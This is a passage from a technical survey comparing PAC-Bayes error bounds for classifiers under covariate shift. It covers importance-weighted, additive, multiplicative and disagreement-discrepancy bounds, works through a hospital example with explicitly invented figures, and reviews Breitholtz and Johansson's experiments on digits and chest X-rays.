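A third option is to estimate V from the evaluation examples, as *empirical Bernstein* bounds do. For the hospital, the estimate is (34 × 36 + 66 × 0.54)/5,000, or about 0.25, well below the average squared weight of 2.3.

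V needs its own PAC-Bayes bound because its sample value may be too low, and this bound and the one on R(T) have to share δ. The allowance for sampling error is large because w²·loss can be as large as β². With the coin-flip form, the hospital's upper limit on V is 1.0, four times the sample value. Substituting this into the inequality for R(T) gives a bound of about 0.20, compared with 0.222 for the linear form.

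The allowance contains a term that grows with β² but shrinks like 1/m, so the method becomes more useful with more data. It helps most when the errors occur mainly on images with small weights. If they occur on the images with the largest weight, V is close to β·R(T) and the method doesn't help.

### The coin-flip form on the rescaled loss

The simplest improvement is to keep the division by β and replace the linear form with the coin-flip form. The bound is then β times the largest q that satisfies

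kl(r_w/β ‖ q) ≤ (KL + ln(2√m/δ))/m

This is valid because the coin-flip form holds for any loss between 0 and 1. It adds no bias and has no constant to tune. For the hospital, r_w/β is 0.0083, the largest q is 0.0305, and the bound is 0.183. With no weighted errors, the bound would be 0.069, about half of what the linear form gives.

The square-root form is a poor choice here. Enabe and Provasi use it for weighted losses that lie between 0 and 1. Larger weights require rescaling, which puts β outside the square root. The margin is then β√(K/2), where K is the same as in the coin-flip form. For the hospital, this margin alone is 0.46.

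The correction for sampling a finite number of networks also applies to the rescaled loss. With 150,000 networks and δ′ = 0.01, it raises the hospital's weighted error from 0.050 to 0.055 before the main bound is applied.

### Clipping and other ways to shrink the weights

Clipping replaces β with a smaller threshold c, but the bound must then include the allowance described earlier, which is 1 minus the average clipped weight. This allowance does not shrink with more data.

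Whether clipping helps depends on the sample size. Suppose that in the digit task the weighted error is 0.05, the errors are spread evenly over the images, and the KL is 50. Clipping the weights at 5 affects only the MNIST-M zeros and requires an allowance of 0.05.

| Evaluation examples | Coin-flip form, β = 11 | Clipped at 5, with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.257 | 0.213 |
| 50,000 | 0.095 | 0.125 |

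*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes two smoother alternatives. *Flattened* weights are w raised to a power between 0 and 1. *Relative* weights are w/(1 − a + a·w) for a constant a between 0 and 1, so they never exceed 1/a. With a = 0.1, the hospital's weight of 6 becomes 4.

Each change needs its own allowance, equal to the source average of the amount by which the new weight falls short of w. For the relative weights in this example, that is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. Enabe and Provasi recommend flattened weights for training only, since flattened weights no longer describe the target distribution even if the original weights were exact. They also consider rescaling clipped weights to average 1 again. This gives a proper distribution, but not the target, so the rescaled weights still need an allowance.

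### Weighting the correct answers instead

Most PAC-Bayes work on shrunken weights since 2023 comes from *off-policy learning*. A music service, for example, might use a log of which songs its current recommender chose, and whether people listened to them, to estimate how well a new recommender would do. The weight of a logged choice is the probability that the new recommender would make it, divided by the probability that the current one did. The log usually contains the current recommender's probabilities, so nobody has to estimate the weights.

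These works use a cost between −1 and 0, where −1 is a success, so an upper limit on the cost gives a lower limit on the success rate. Shrinking the weights can only lower the estimated success rate, so the lower limit stays valid without a correction for the shrinking. For an error rate, shrinking the weights is unsafe because it lowers the estimated number of errors.

The hospital can move to the safe side by weighting its correct answers. The weights average 1 over the source, so

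R(T) = 1 − source average of w(x)·(1 − loss)

If the sample contains too few images with large weights, the weighted error may be too low, but the weighted accuracy is also too low, which raises the bound.

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, looked for the way of shrinking weights that gives the tightest bound. If the bound uses only the second moment of the weighted costs, the best choice is to clip each weighted cost at 1/λ. If it uses all the moments, the best choice is to leave the weights alone and take a logarithm. Their PAC-Bayes bound carries over to the hospital's problem by setting the cost to the loss minus 1:

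R(T) ≤ 1 − (exp(A − K) − 1)/λ

Here K is (KL + ln(1/δ))/m, and A is the average over the evaluation examples of ln(1 + λw) times the share of the posterior that labels the example correctly. The logarithm smoothly reduces the effect of large weights. For small λ, ln(1 + λw)/λ is close to w, and for larger λ it grows much more slowly than w. The bound does not contain β, so it holds even when the weights have no upper limit. As usual, λ must come from a list fixed in advance.

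The next table compares the variants for the hospital. The linear form, logarithmic smoothing and both second-moment variants include a correction for choosing among ten constants. The last column gives the values for a classifier that makes no errors on the evaluation images.

| Variant | Bound, weighted error 0.05 | Bound, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, rescaled | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Average squared weight | 0.28 | 0.23 |
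| Linear | 0.222 | 0.133 |
| Clipped at 5, coin flip | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| Estimated second moment | 0.20 | 0.097 |
| Coin flip, rescaled | 0.183 | 0.069 |
| Logarithmic smoothing of the accuracy | 0.178 | 0.137 |

Logarithmic smoothing is marginally the best variant at a weighted error of 0.05 and one of the weaker ones when there are no errors. Even without errors, a network's weighted accuracy fluctuates with the number of heavy images in the sample, so the margin does not shrink sharply as it does in the coin-flip form. The coin-flip form is the sensible default for accurate networks with a moderate β, while logarithmic smoothing is more useful when β is very large or unknown.

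### What the off-policy experiments found

Sakhi and colleagues first tested their bounds without a KL term, on recommenders fixed in advance. They turned classification datasets into logs by letting a flawed classifier choose labels and recording only whether each choice succeeded. The table shows the relative gap between each bound and the true risk on kropt, a dataset of chess endgames. *Implicit exploration*, a method from 2024, adds a constant to the denominator of each weight.

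| Logged choices | Empirical Bernstein with clipping | Second moment with clipping | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.917 | 0.364 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 2,048 | 0.441 | 0.197 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| 16,384 | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

The empirical Bernstein bound is the loosest at every size. Logarithmic smoothing is the tightest, and Sakhi and colleagues prove that it is never looser than implicit exploration with the same λ. However, it is only slightly tighter than the other two, and the difference is negligible at 256 choices.

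They then learned recommenders by minimising PAC-Bayes bounds in 200 settings built from four datasets, and measured improvement over the old recommender as a share of the largest improvement possible. With logarithmic smoothing, the bound guaranteed 26% on average and the actual improvement was 37%. The guarantee was clearly better than those from clipping, exponential smoothing (which raises the old recommender's probability to a power) and implicit exploration. The recommenders learned with logarithmic smoothing were no better than those learned with implicit exploration.

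Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, ask whether it matters how the weights are shrunk. Earlier comparisons changed both the weights and the bound, so the paper proves one bound that covers all the common schemes. This bound contains two KL terms, λ/2 times a second moment of the shrunken weights, and a bias term. For most schemes the bias term is 1 minus the average shrunken weight, the same allowance as for clipping above. It appears because the bound is two-sided and so must also limit how overcautious the estimate can be.

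On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained an old recommender on 5% of the images and built its log from the other 95%. Clipping, implicit exploration and exponential smoothing gave similar success rates. A fourth scheme, which caps weights much as relative weights do, did worse. They conclude that the gains one of their earlier papers credited to exponential smoothing may have come from that paper's bound instead.

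This is evidence about training rather than certificates. When Aouali and colleagues minimised the bound to compare the schemes, they used the λ that was best for the data, which their theorem does not allow. Both sets of learning experiments used recommenders that were linear in fixed features, so they give little evidence about how these bounds behave when the KL comes from a deep network.

Haddouche and Sakhi (2025), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, identify the weakness shown in the last column of the hospital table. Even if the old recommender is already optimal, the second-moment term does not vanish, so the bound on the gap between the learned recommender and the optimum shrinks only as 1/√m. They attribute this to the quantity being estimated rather than to the proof, and adjust both the objective and its estimator to get faster convergence under mild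 conditions.

They also extend the bound to data that arrive in batches. It holds simultaneously after every batch, with a single δ, as long as λ, the batch size and the prior stay fixed. Each new recommender may depend on all the earlier data.

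## Why the three forms give different values: a worked comparison

The three bounds use the same network, samples and KL, so we can compute them from one set of inputs and see where their values diverge. All figures below are invented and describe a two-class network evaluated on m = 40,000 labelled source images and n = 40,000 unlabelled target images, with δ = 0.05 and β = 11.

| Quantity | Source | Target |
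|---|---|---|
| Disagreement d | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Joint error e | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Risk (d/2 + e) | 0.030 | 0.060 |

The images the network gets wrong are on average twice as common in the target as in the source, so its target risk is twice its source risk. Covariate shift and overlap hold, the density ratios are exact, and the sample values equal the true ones. The weighted empirical risk r_w is therefore 0.060. λ, the difference between the joint errors, is 0.025.

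We evaluate each bound in three cases. The first has KL = 50, as a learned prior might give, and the second has KL = 5,000, as a random prior might give. The third has KL = 50 and no shift, so β is 1 and the target figures equal the source figures. We choose the best constants for each case and do not correct for that choice. At KL = 50, correcting for up to 289 combinations of constants would raise each value by less than 0.005.

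### The arithmetic

The importance-weighted bound is r_w/γ + βK/(2γ(1 − γ)), with K = (KL + ln(1/δ))/m.

| | KL = 50 | KL = 5,000 | No shift, KL = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 52.996/40,000 = 0.001325 | 5,002.996/40,000 = 0.12507 | 0.001325 |
| Best γ | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Weighted error | 0.060/0.75 = 0.0800 | 0.060/0.51 = 0.1176 | 0.030/0.87 = 0.0345 |
| Complexity | 11 × 0.001325/0.375 = 0.0389 | 11 × 0.12507/0.4998 = 2.7527 | 0.001325/0.2262 = 0.0059 |
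| **Bound** | **0.119** | **2.87** | **0.040** |

The additive bound is ω′r + ½a′·\|d(T) − d(S)\| + (ω′/ω + a′/a)·K + λ + ½(a′ − 1), where K = (KL + ln(3/δ))/m.

| | KL = 50 | KL = 5,000 | No shift, KL = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 54.094/40,000 = 0.001352 | 5,004.094/40,000 = 0.12510 | 0.001352 |
| Best ω, and ω′ | 0.29, 1.152 | 1.96, 2.281 | 0.29, 1.152 |
| Best a, and a′ | 0.05, 1.0508 | 0.43, 1.4909 | 0.05, 1.0508 |
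| Source risk | 1.152 × 0.030 = 0.0346 | 2.281 × 0.030 = 0.0684 | 0.0346 |
| Half the domain disagreement | ½ × 1.0508 × 0.010 = 0.0053 | ½ × 1.4909 × 0.010 = 0.0075 | 0 |
| Complexity | (3.972 + 21.017) × 0.001352 = 0.0338 | (1.164 + 3.467) × 0.12510 = 0.5793 | 0.0338 |
| λ | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0 |
| ½(a′ − 1) | 0.0254 | 0.2454 | 0.0254 |
| **Bound** | **0.124** | **0.93** | **0.094** |

The multiplicative bound is ½a′·d(T) + b′β·e(S) + (a′/a + b′β/b)·K, with K = (2·KL + ln(2/δ))/m.

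| | KL = 50 | KL = 5,000 | No shift, KL = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 103.689/40,000 = 0.002592 | 10,003.689/40,000 = 0.25009 | 0.002592 |
| Best a, and a′ | 0.65, 1.360 | 3.4, 3.517 | 0.87, 1.497 |
| Best b, and b′ | 0.42, 1.2247 | 2.6, 2.8086 | 0.42, 1.2247 |
| Half the target disagreement | ½ × 1.360 × 0.020 = 0.0136 | ½ × 3.517 × 0.020 = 0.0352 | ½ × 1.497 × 0.010 = 0.0075 |
| Source joint error | 1.2247 × 11 × 0.025 = 0.3368 | 2.8086 × 11 × 0.025 = 0.7724 | 1.2247 × 0.025 = 0.0306 |
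| Complexity, disagreement | 2.092 × 0.002592 = 0.0054 | 1.0345 × 0.25009 = 0.2587 | 1.721 × 0.002592 = 0.0045 |
| Complexity, joint error | 2.916 × 11 × 0.002592 = 0.0831 | 1.0802 × 11 × 0.25009 = 2.972 | 2.916 × 0.002592 = 0.0076 |
| **Bound** | **0.439** | **4.04** | **0.050** |

The next table puts the results side by side and adds what each bound would give with unlimited data, when K is zero.

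| Form | Unlimited data | KL = 50 | KL = 5,000 | No shift, KL = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | 0.060 | 0.119 | 2.87 | 0.040 |
| Additive, λ included | 0.060 | 0.124 | 0.93 | 0.094 |
| Multiplicative | 0.285 | 0.439 | 4.04 | 0.050 |
| True target risk | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.030 |

### What remains with unlimited data

With unlimited data, importance weighting gives exactly the target risk, because each error counts in proportion to how common its image is in the target.

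The additive form is also exact here, at 0.030 + 0.005 + 0.025 = 0.060, because disagreement and joint error are both higher in the target. If the two columns were swapped, it would give 0.090 for a target risk of 0.030, because its derivation takes absolute values, a step Germain and colleagues call a crude approximation.

The multiplicative form gives at least 0.010 + 11 × 0.025 = 0.285 however much data there is. The images that both networks misclassify have an average weight of 2, but the bound gives them all a weight of 11. At KL = 50, this accounts for 0.225 of the 0.379 by which the bound exceeds the true risk, and more source labels can't reduce it. Using a moment of the weights instead of their maximum might help a little. If the weights were distributed as in the digit task, the third moment would lower the limit on the target joint error from 0.275 to about 0.22.

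### What finite data add

The rest of each bound allows for sampling error. β multiplies K in the importance-weighted and multiplicative forms but not in the additive form, where the source risk and the disagreements need no weights.

When K is small, the main part of the importance-weighted margin is √(2β·r_w·K). The main part of the additive margin is √(2K), which comes from estimating the domain disagreement. At KL = 50, these are 0.042 and 0.052. So for small K, the importance-weighted margin is smaller whenever β·r_w is below 1, and here β·r_w is 0.66. The additive margin doesn't shrink when the network makes fewer errors, because the published derivation pairs source and target images.

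When K is large, the importance-weighted bound is at least r_w + 2βK. At KL = 5,000 the second term is 2.75, while √(2K) is 0.50. In this example the importance-weighted and additive bounds cross at a KL of about 85 nats. The multiplicative bound becomes vacuous at about 600 nats, the importance-weighted bound at about 1,600 and the additive bound at about 5,650. In their published versions, then, the importance-weighted bound is tighter than the additive bound only when the prior is good.

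The case without shift shows how much each form's adjustments for shift loosen the bound. The importance-weighted form reduces to the ordinary linear bound. The multiplicative form is 0.010 higher because it estimates two quantities instead of one and doubles the KL term. The additive form is 0.054 higher, entirely because it allows for a difference in disagreement that is zero here.

### The same numbers with the coin-flip inequality

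Some of these differences come from the inequality used to derive each published bound, not from how the bound treats the shift. We can separate the two effects by applying the coin-flip inequality to all three forms.

| Form | KL = 50 | KL = 5,000 | No shift, KL = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | 0.115 | 1.52 | 0.040 |
| Additive, λ included | 0.079 | 0.36 | 0.048 |
| Multiplicative | 0.438 | 3.35 | 0.048 |

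At KL = 50 the steps are as follows.

- **Importance-weighted:** r_w/β is 0.00545, the largest risk compatible with it is 0.01048, and 11 × 0.01048 = 0.115.
- **Additive:** the source risk is at most 0.0403, the target disagreement at most 0.0322 and the source disagreement at least 0.0043. The bound is 0.0403 + ½ × (0.0322 − 0.0043) + 0.025 = 0.079.
- **Multiplicative:** the source joint error is at most 0.03834, and ½ × 0.0322 + 11 × 0.03834 = 0.438.

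The multiplicative value hardly changes because, as Foong and colleagues explain, Catoni's original bound with its best constant equals the coin-flip form without the ln(2√m) term. Germain and colleagues use a slightly looser simplification of Catoni's bound.

The additive value falls by a third and is now the lowest whenever there is a shift, even with the good prior. The narrow advantage of importance weighting at KL = 50 therefore depends on which inequality is used, while the multiplicative form is the loosest under both.

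But the additive form has an unfair advantage here, because 0.025 of its value comes from λ, which we know only because we invented the target labels. If the hospital had to bound λ through β, the additive value would be about 0.44, the same as the multiplicative value.

Germain and colleagues also point out a fourth possibility under covariate shift and overlap, where the target risk equals half the target disagreement plus the *weighted* joint error on the source. Like the multiplicative form, this uses unlabelled target images, but it replaces β with the actual weights. With the coin-flip inequality it gives 0.016 + 0.126 = 0.142 at KL = 50, far better than 0.438. It is still worse than plain importance weighting because working with pairs of networks doubles KL.

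### Which bound to compute

The choice of bound depends mostly on what is known about the target. The table lists which one to use in each situation and its value for the example at KL = 50.

| What is known | What to compute | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for a few hundred random target images | Exact binomial limit | 0.088 |
| Covariate shift, overlap, and the weight of every source image | Importance-weighted form | 0.115 |
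| Covariate shift, overlap, and only β | Multiplicative form | 0.438 |
| Covariate shift but no overlap, with a smooth expected loss | MMD bound | 0.081 + MMD |
| No overlap, but a plausible limit on how the labelling can behave | Disagreement discrepancy | 0.044 + discrepancy |
| None of these | No valid bound exists | |

The additive form has no row because it gives no certificate without target labels, but it is still useful for analysing experiments where those labels exist.

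**Weights for every image.** Breitholtz and Johansson recommend the importance-weighted bound with a learned prior whenever overlap is credible. The bound's main risk is inaccurate weights. Under Enabe and Provasi's inequality, allowing for a root-mean-square error of 0.3 in the weights would raise the bound to 0.167.

The multiplicative form is useful only when β is small. If the target consists of the 40% of source patients who are women, β is 2.5, and the published bound for the example falls from 0.439 to 0.114. If the source records also give the patients' sex, the weights are known too, and the importance-weighted bound is 0.084.

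When the domains do not overlap and the loss is smooth, Breitholtz and Johansson suggest the MMD bound as the most promising of those they studied. In the example, this bound is the sum of 0.040 for the source risk, 0.041 for sampling error in the MMD estimate, and the MMD itself. To match the published importance-weighted value of 0.119, the MMD would have to be below about 0.037, which is unlikely for raw images from two real hospitals.

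**No overlap, limited labelling.** Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid density ratios altogether. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the network on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic is a linear classifier on the network's own features. Its *disagreement discrepancy* is the rate at which it disagrees with the network on the target minus the rate on the source. The bound is

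target risk ≤ source risk + discrepancy + √((m + 4n)·ln(1/δ)/(2mn))

The last term is 0.014 in the example. The bound covers a single fixed network, and it contains neither KL nor β.

The bound relies on the assumption that the true labels' discrepancy with the network is no larger than the critic's. In the example, the true labels have a discrepancy of 0.060 − 0.030 = 0.030, so any critic that reaches at least 0.030 satisfies the assumption. A critic that reached 0.08 would give a bound of 0.124. If the critic's discrepancy is below 0.030, the bound can fall below the true risk.

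Rosenfeld and Garg report that the bound held in nearly every test on a wide range of image benchmarks, and that it stayed informative even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The few violations all involved one type of learned representation. This is good evidence, but only about past shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error.

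The critic also has to come close to the largest possible discrepancy, and the usual way to find it is to minimise a surrogate loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that minimising these surrogates perfectly need not give the critic with the largest discrepancy. It proposes a replacement, which proved much more robust when the target data were chosen adversarially.

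### Three hundred target labels

The first row of the table gives a tighter bound than any the hospital could compute without target labels. Suppose a radiologist labels 300 random target images, and the random classifier, drawing fresh weights for each image, errs on 18 of them, or 6%, which equals its true target risk. The exact binomial limit is then 0.088, and the looser Chernoff bound is 0.099. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) explains that the binomial limit is perfectly tight because the calculation inverts the binomial probability itself rather than a simpler approximation.

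The limit requires only a random sample from the target. It doesn't assume covariate shift or overlap, and it doesn't involve KL, β or the weights. To reach 0.088 at KL = 50, the published importance-weighted bound would need about 133,000 source labels instead of 40,000. With 100 target labels and 6 errors, the limit is 0.115, the same as the coin-flip importance-weighted bound from all 40,000 source labels.

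With only 300 examples, the limit varies with the sample drawn. In nearly nine samples out of ten, the classifier would make between 12 and 24 errors, and the limit would lie between 0.064 and 0.111. This whole range is below the importance-weighted bound.

One might still want a PAC-Bayes bound because it covers all posteriors at once, whereas a held-out test needs a correction for the number of classifiers tried. But that correction is small. If the hospital compares ten classifiers on the same 300 images and keeps the best, which makes 18 errors, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.104. The hospital would have to compare a great many classifiers before the PAC-Bayes bound's advantage mattered.

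The second, that holding out data weakens the classifier, matters little here because the network trains on tens of thousands of source images. Setting aside 300 target labels barely affects it unless the hospital wanted to use them to adapt the network to its own patients. According to Foong and colleagues, John Langford found in 2005 that test-set bounds beat PAC-Bayes bounds on datasets of about 145 examples, even without any shift.

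Target labels also make it possible to estimate λ, but this doesn't make the additive form useful. Estimating λ requires counting how often two networks both err on labelled target images, and the same images can be used to estimate the risk directly.

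## The three forms measured on three architectures

The worked comparison used invented figures. Breitholtz and Johansson measured the three forms and the MMD bound on trained networks, in two tasks where they knew the density ratios.

### How they arrived at four bounds

Of the 25 published bounds in their survey, 22 contain a term that requires target labels to estimate, even under covariate shift and overlap. They judge 16 of the 25 intractable for neural networks. Three bounds remained after this screening: the multiplicative bound of Germain and colleagues, the importance-weighting bound of Cortes and colleagues, and a 2012 bound by Chao Zhang and two co-authors that uses distances from the same family as MMD.

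Cortes's and Zhang's bounds measure complexity by how many essentially different functions a family of classifiers contains. Nobody can compute this for a neural network, and replacing it with the VC dimension makes the bounds vacuous. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore kept the way each bound handles shift but replaced its complexity measure with McAllester's linear form, which gave the importance-weighted form and the MMD bound. They also kept the additive PAC-Bayes bound, using the target labels for λ.

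### The experiment

Both tasks have two classes, and the way the datasets were mixed gives a β of about 11 in each. In the digit task the network separates 0–4 from 5–9, and in the X-ray task it separates "No Finding" from all other labels. Labels marked uncertain in CheXpert were treated as positive, and the X-rays were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels so that the same networks could handle both tasks.

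The three networks are a modified LeNet-5, a fully connected network with layers of 1,024, 600, 600 and 2 units (about 977,000 weights), and the much larger ResNet50. Each run learned its prior from a fraction α of the source data and then trained the posterior for five epochs. The learning rate was 0.003 for the two smaller networks and 0.0003 for ResNet50.

The bounds were computed at checkpoints saved ten times during the first of the five epochs and once at the end of each later epoch. The source has about as many images of each digit as MNIST, for a total of about 70,000. With α = 0.3, about 49,000 digit images or 172,000 X-rays remain for evaluation.

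The plots use σ = 0.03 or σ = 0.003. The formulas put σ where the variance normally goes, so it is unclear whether 0.03 is the standard deviation or the variance. This matters for reproducing the results, because KL would be 33 times larger if 0.03 is the standard deviation.

They repeated everything with five random seeds, except the test of image size, which used one.

### Results without a learned prior

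With a prior centred on random initial weights, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. Breitholtz and Johansson give the bound values only in plots. The scale of the plot for LeNet-5 on the digits runs to 5.

An untrained network would have a better bound. If the posterior stays at the prior, KL is zero and the random classifier errs on about half the images. With 70,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and the same list of constants, the importance-weighted bound is then 0.54. These bounds are vacuous because the weights move so far from the prior that the increase in KL raises the bound by more than the improved accuracy lowers it.

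### Results with a learned prior

A learned prior tightened all four bounds substantially, and some fell below 1. The table gives their order and the terms that make up most of each bound.

| Bound | Needs target labels | Result | Largest terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | yes, for λ | tightest on both tasks | λ while KL is small, then KL |
| Importance-weighted | no | close behind the additive bound | weighted error, then KL times β |
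| Multiplicative | no | generally looser than both | joint error and KL, both times β |
| MMD | no | looser | MMD at first, then KL |

The importance-weighted bound is therefore the tightest that a practitioner could compute. *Towards practical and provable domain adaptation* (Breitholtz, 2023) adds that the multiplicative and MMD bounds "struggle to remain tight" even on the digits.

The next table gives rough readings from plots of each bound's lowest value at different α. The range runs from the tightest form at its best α to the loosest form at its worst. The reading for LeNet-5 on the digits is the least precise because the plot's scale has marks only every 0.5.

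| Network | Digits | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.5 or lower, to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Fully connected | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| ResNet50 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

Breitholtz and Johansson conclude that the importance-weighted bound is both computable and tight here, where "tight" means close to the error in deployment, or at least below 1. For most of these networks, though, the bound is at best slightly below the error rate of a coin toss.

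### The narrow lead of the additive bound

The additive bound has an advantage because part of it is computed from the target labels. Its lead over the importance-weighted bound may also come from the lists of constants, since the list for γ has a gap between 0.5 and 0.99, where the best value often lies when KL is small.

A hypothetical network has a source risk of 0.03 and a target risk of 0.05, with half the domain disagreement equal to 0.005 and λ = 0.015. With 49,000 evaluation examples, β = 11, a KL of 5 nats, δ = 0.05 and the published lists, the additive bound is 0.087 and the importance-weighted bound is 0.104. With ten values of γ from 0.5 to 0.95, the importance-weighted bound falls to 0.068, below the additive bound.

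In practice, this affects only the part of training where KL is small. But the importance-weighted bound reaches its minimum there, so the published gap between it and the additive bound is weak evidence that the additive form is tighter.

### How the terms change during training

At the first checkpoints the posterior is still close to the learned prior, so KL is small and each bound depends mostly on its other terms. The main one for the MMD bound is the distance between the raw images, and for the additive bound it can be λ. The multiplicative bound starts high because, with β = 11, it is vacuous whenever two sampled networks are both wrong on more than 9% of the source images, regardless of KL and the amount of data.

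As training continues, the weights move away from the prior mean, KL grows, and eventually every bound rises. With the evaluation samples available at α = 0.3, the importance-weighted bound must be vacuous once KL passes about 2,200 nats on the digits or 7,800 on the X-rays. At a standard deviation of 0.03, 2,200 nats corresponds to a distance of 2 between the trained weights and the prior mean, which in the fully connected network means a typical weight has moved by only 0.002.

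The multiplicative and importance-weighted bounds multiply KL by β, and Breitholtz and Johansson regard this interaction between shift and KL as a main source of looseness in those bounds. The additive and MMD bounds do not multiply KL by β, so the same movement of the posterior away from the prior increases them less.

### Architecture, α and image size

On both tasks, the loosest values in the plots grow with network size, from LeNet-5 to ResNet50, while the tightest values differ much less. However, ResNet50 was trained with a learning rate ten times lower, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of training.

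Using some of the data for the prior gave tighter bounds than using none, but the bounds rose again at large α. Dziugaite and colleagues had found a similar pattern without any shift. Under shift, having fewer evaluation examples loosens the bound more, because β multiplies the complexity term. On the digits, α = 0.3 leaves 49,000 evaluation examples and α = 0.9 leaves 7,000. With a KL of 200 nats and γ = 0.5, the complexity term of the importance-weighted bound is 0.09 at α = 0.3 and 0.64 at α = 0.9.

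To test the effect of image size, they trained ResNet50 on X-rays of 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. The target error seemed to fall as the images grew, but the lowest bound did not consistently fall with it. They suspect the number of epochs is responsible. ResNet50 has the same number of weights at every image size, so larger images do not raise KL by adding weights. They used a single seed, so the differences could also be noise.

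### Stopping early and choosing a network

In the experiments, the checkpoint with the lowest bound generally did not have the lowest target error, though the mismatch was smaller for the larger architectures. KL keeps growing during training, so the bound can start to rise while the network is still improving. Stopping at the lowest bound would therefore give a valid certificate but a poor choice of network.

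Breitholtz and Johansson suggest pulling the weights towards the prior during training, which would keep the KL divergence small. They did not test this and warn that it might make the classifier worse.

The evidence on choosing between architectures is a little more encouraging, because the networks that performed better tended to have lower bounds. But three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so the rankings by bound and by performance could easily agree on a task by luck. They call these findings inconclusive and ask for a study with more training set-ups.

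### Are the published values guarantees?

The reported values are not strictly valid bounds, mainly because the study estimated the random classifier's error by averaging over five pairs of networks sampled from each posterior, without correcting for the small number of draws. With the correction at δ′ = 0.01, even ten networks that made no errors would certify only that the average error is at most 0.41. Five pairs that never err together would certify only that the joint error is at most 0.65, which the factor β raises to 7.2. After the correction, every multiplicative bound in the study would be vacuous, and no bound of any form could fall below 0.41.

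The true averages are probably close to the estimates, and all four bounds use the same draws, so the correction is less likely to change the order of the bounds than their values. The main obstacle to fixing the problem is computing time. The experiments already needed 50 predictions per data point for each choice of prior, and sampling 150,000 networks, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did, would multiply that number by 15,000.

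The theorem's allowance for sampling error, about 0.037 for 49,000 images from each side, also does not cover the MMD values computed in the experiments. The allowance applies to an estimate of MMD that compares every image with every other. The experiments used a faster estimate that compares each image with only a few others, without adjusting for its variance.

They describe a correction for choosing the constants, but none for reporting the best α. Correcting for nine values of α would add 2.2 nats to the complexity term, which is usually negligible.

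Breitholtz and Johansson assume that the density ratios are exact, and in these two tasks they are, by construction. This construction makes the X-ray task much easier than it looks. The source contains a random fifth of ChestX-ray14 and the target is the rest of the same collection, so the source already includes labelled images from the target distribution.

With α = 0.3, about 15,700 of the 172,000 evaluation images come from ChestX-ray14. Only these count towards the weighted error, and β/m equals 1/15,700. The importance-weighted bound is therefore identical to McAllester's ordinary bound on 15,700 labelled target images with no distribution shift. Someone with that many labelled target images could instead hold them out of training and use an exact binomial test, which would bound the true error at about 20.5% for a network with a 20% test error.

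The X-ray result shows that importance weighting correctly discards irrelevant source data, but it provides little evidence about a second hospital whose images never appear in the source collection. The digit task is a better test because its weights take many different values, although every kind of target image still appears with labels in the source.

Three further choices limit how far the ordering generalises:

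- **One value of β.** Both tasks have a β of about 11. A smaller β would bring the multiplicative bound closer to the others, and a larger one would favour the additive bound over the importance-weighted one.
- **Two labels.** The experiments turned ten digits into two groups, so they give no evidence about how the additive and multiplicative forms behave with more labels.
- **No adaptation.** The networks trained on unweighted source data. Weighted training might lower the target error, and with it the importance-weighted bound.

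### What later studies add

The later work on bounds under shift does not repeat the comparison, and Breitholtz's 2025 thesis, *Adaptation under Distributional Shifts in Centralized and Federated settings*, only restates the 2022 ordering. The thesis describes a new bound for cases where training data come with extra information, such as a box around the relevant part of an X-ray. Overlap then has to hold only for that extra information and not for the pixels. The summary of the experiments reports how well the classifiers perform but gives no values for the bound. Breitholtz also asks whether overlap becomes more plausible for models pretrained on very large and varied datasets. The 2022 experiments do not test this, because all their networks started from random weights.

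In 2026, Enabe and Provasi computed importance-weighted bounds for networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on tabular data. The samples were fairly large, with 42,093 source records for the bank data and between 99,000 and 196,000 for the census pairs. Enabe and Provasi compared ways of estimating the weights, not the three forms of the bound. The failures under label shift described earlier could not have appeared in the 2022 experiments, because Breitholtz and Johansson built their tasks so that covariate shift would hold.

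Their tightest values come from the artificial problem with two normal distributions, where they used the true importance weights. For a rescaled loss of about 0.02 on the target, the bound was between 0.08 and 0.12 with 100 examples and between 0.03 and 0.05 with 1,000. We can infer almost nothing about deep networks from these values, because the predictor had a single adjustable parameter and its KL was about 1.9 nats.

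This version of the bound holds at every sample size at once, which would help a hospital that wants to keep collecting labels until the bound is low enough. Enabe and Provasi describe the penalty for this as growing like √(log log t) for t examples, but the penalty in their formula is larger. It adds 13.6 nats to the complexity term at t = 10,000 and grows in proportion to ln t.

The most extensive later computation for deep networks uses Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy and covers more than two classes. The resulting bound was consistently non-vacuous. It contains neither KL nor the product of KL and β, so this result fits the 2022 finding that those two terms cause most of the looseness. The result does not confirm the ordering of the three PAC-Bayes forms, because the bound relies on a different assumption.

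The usual losses for training the critic can miss the largest discrepancy, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* gives upper and lower bounds on the shortfall.

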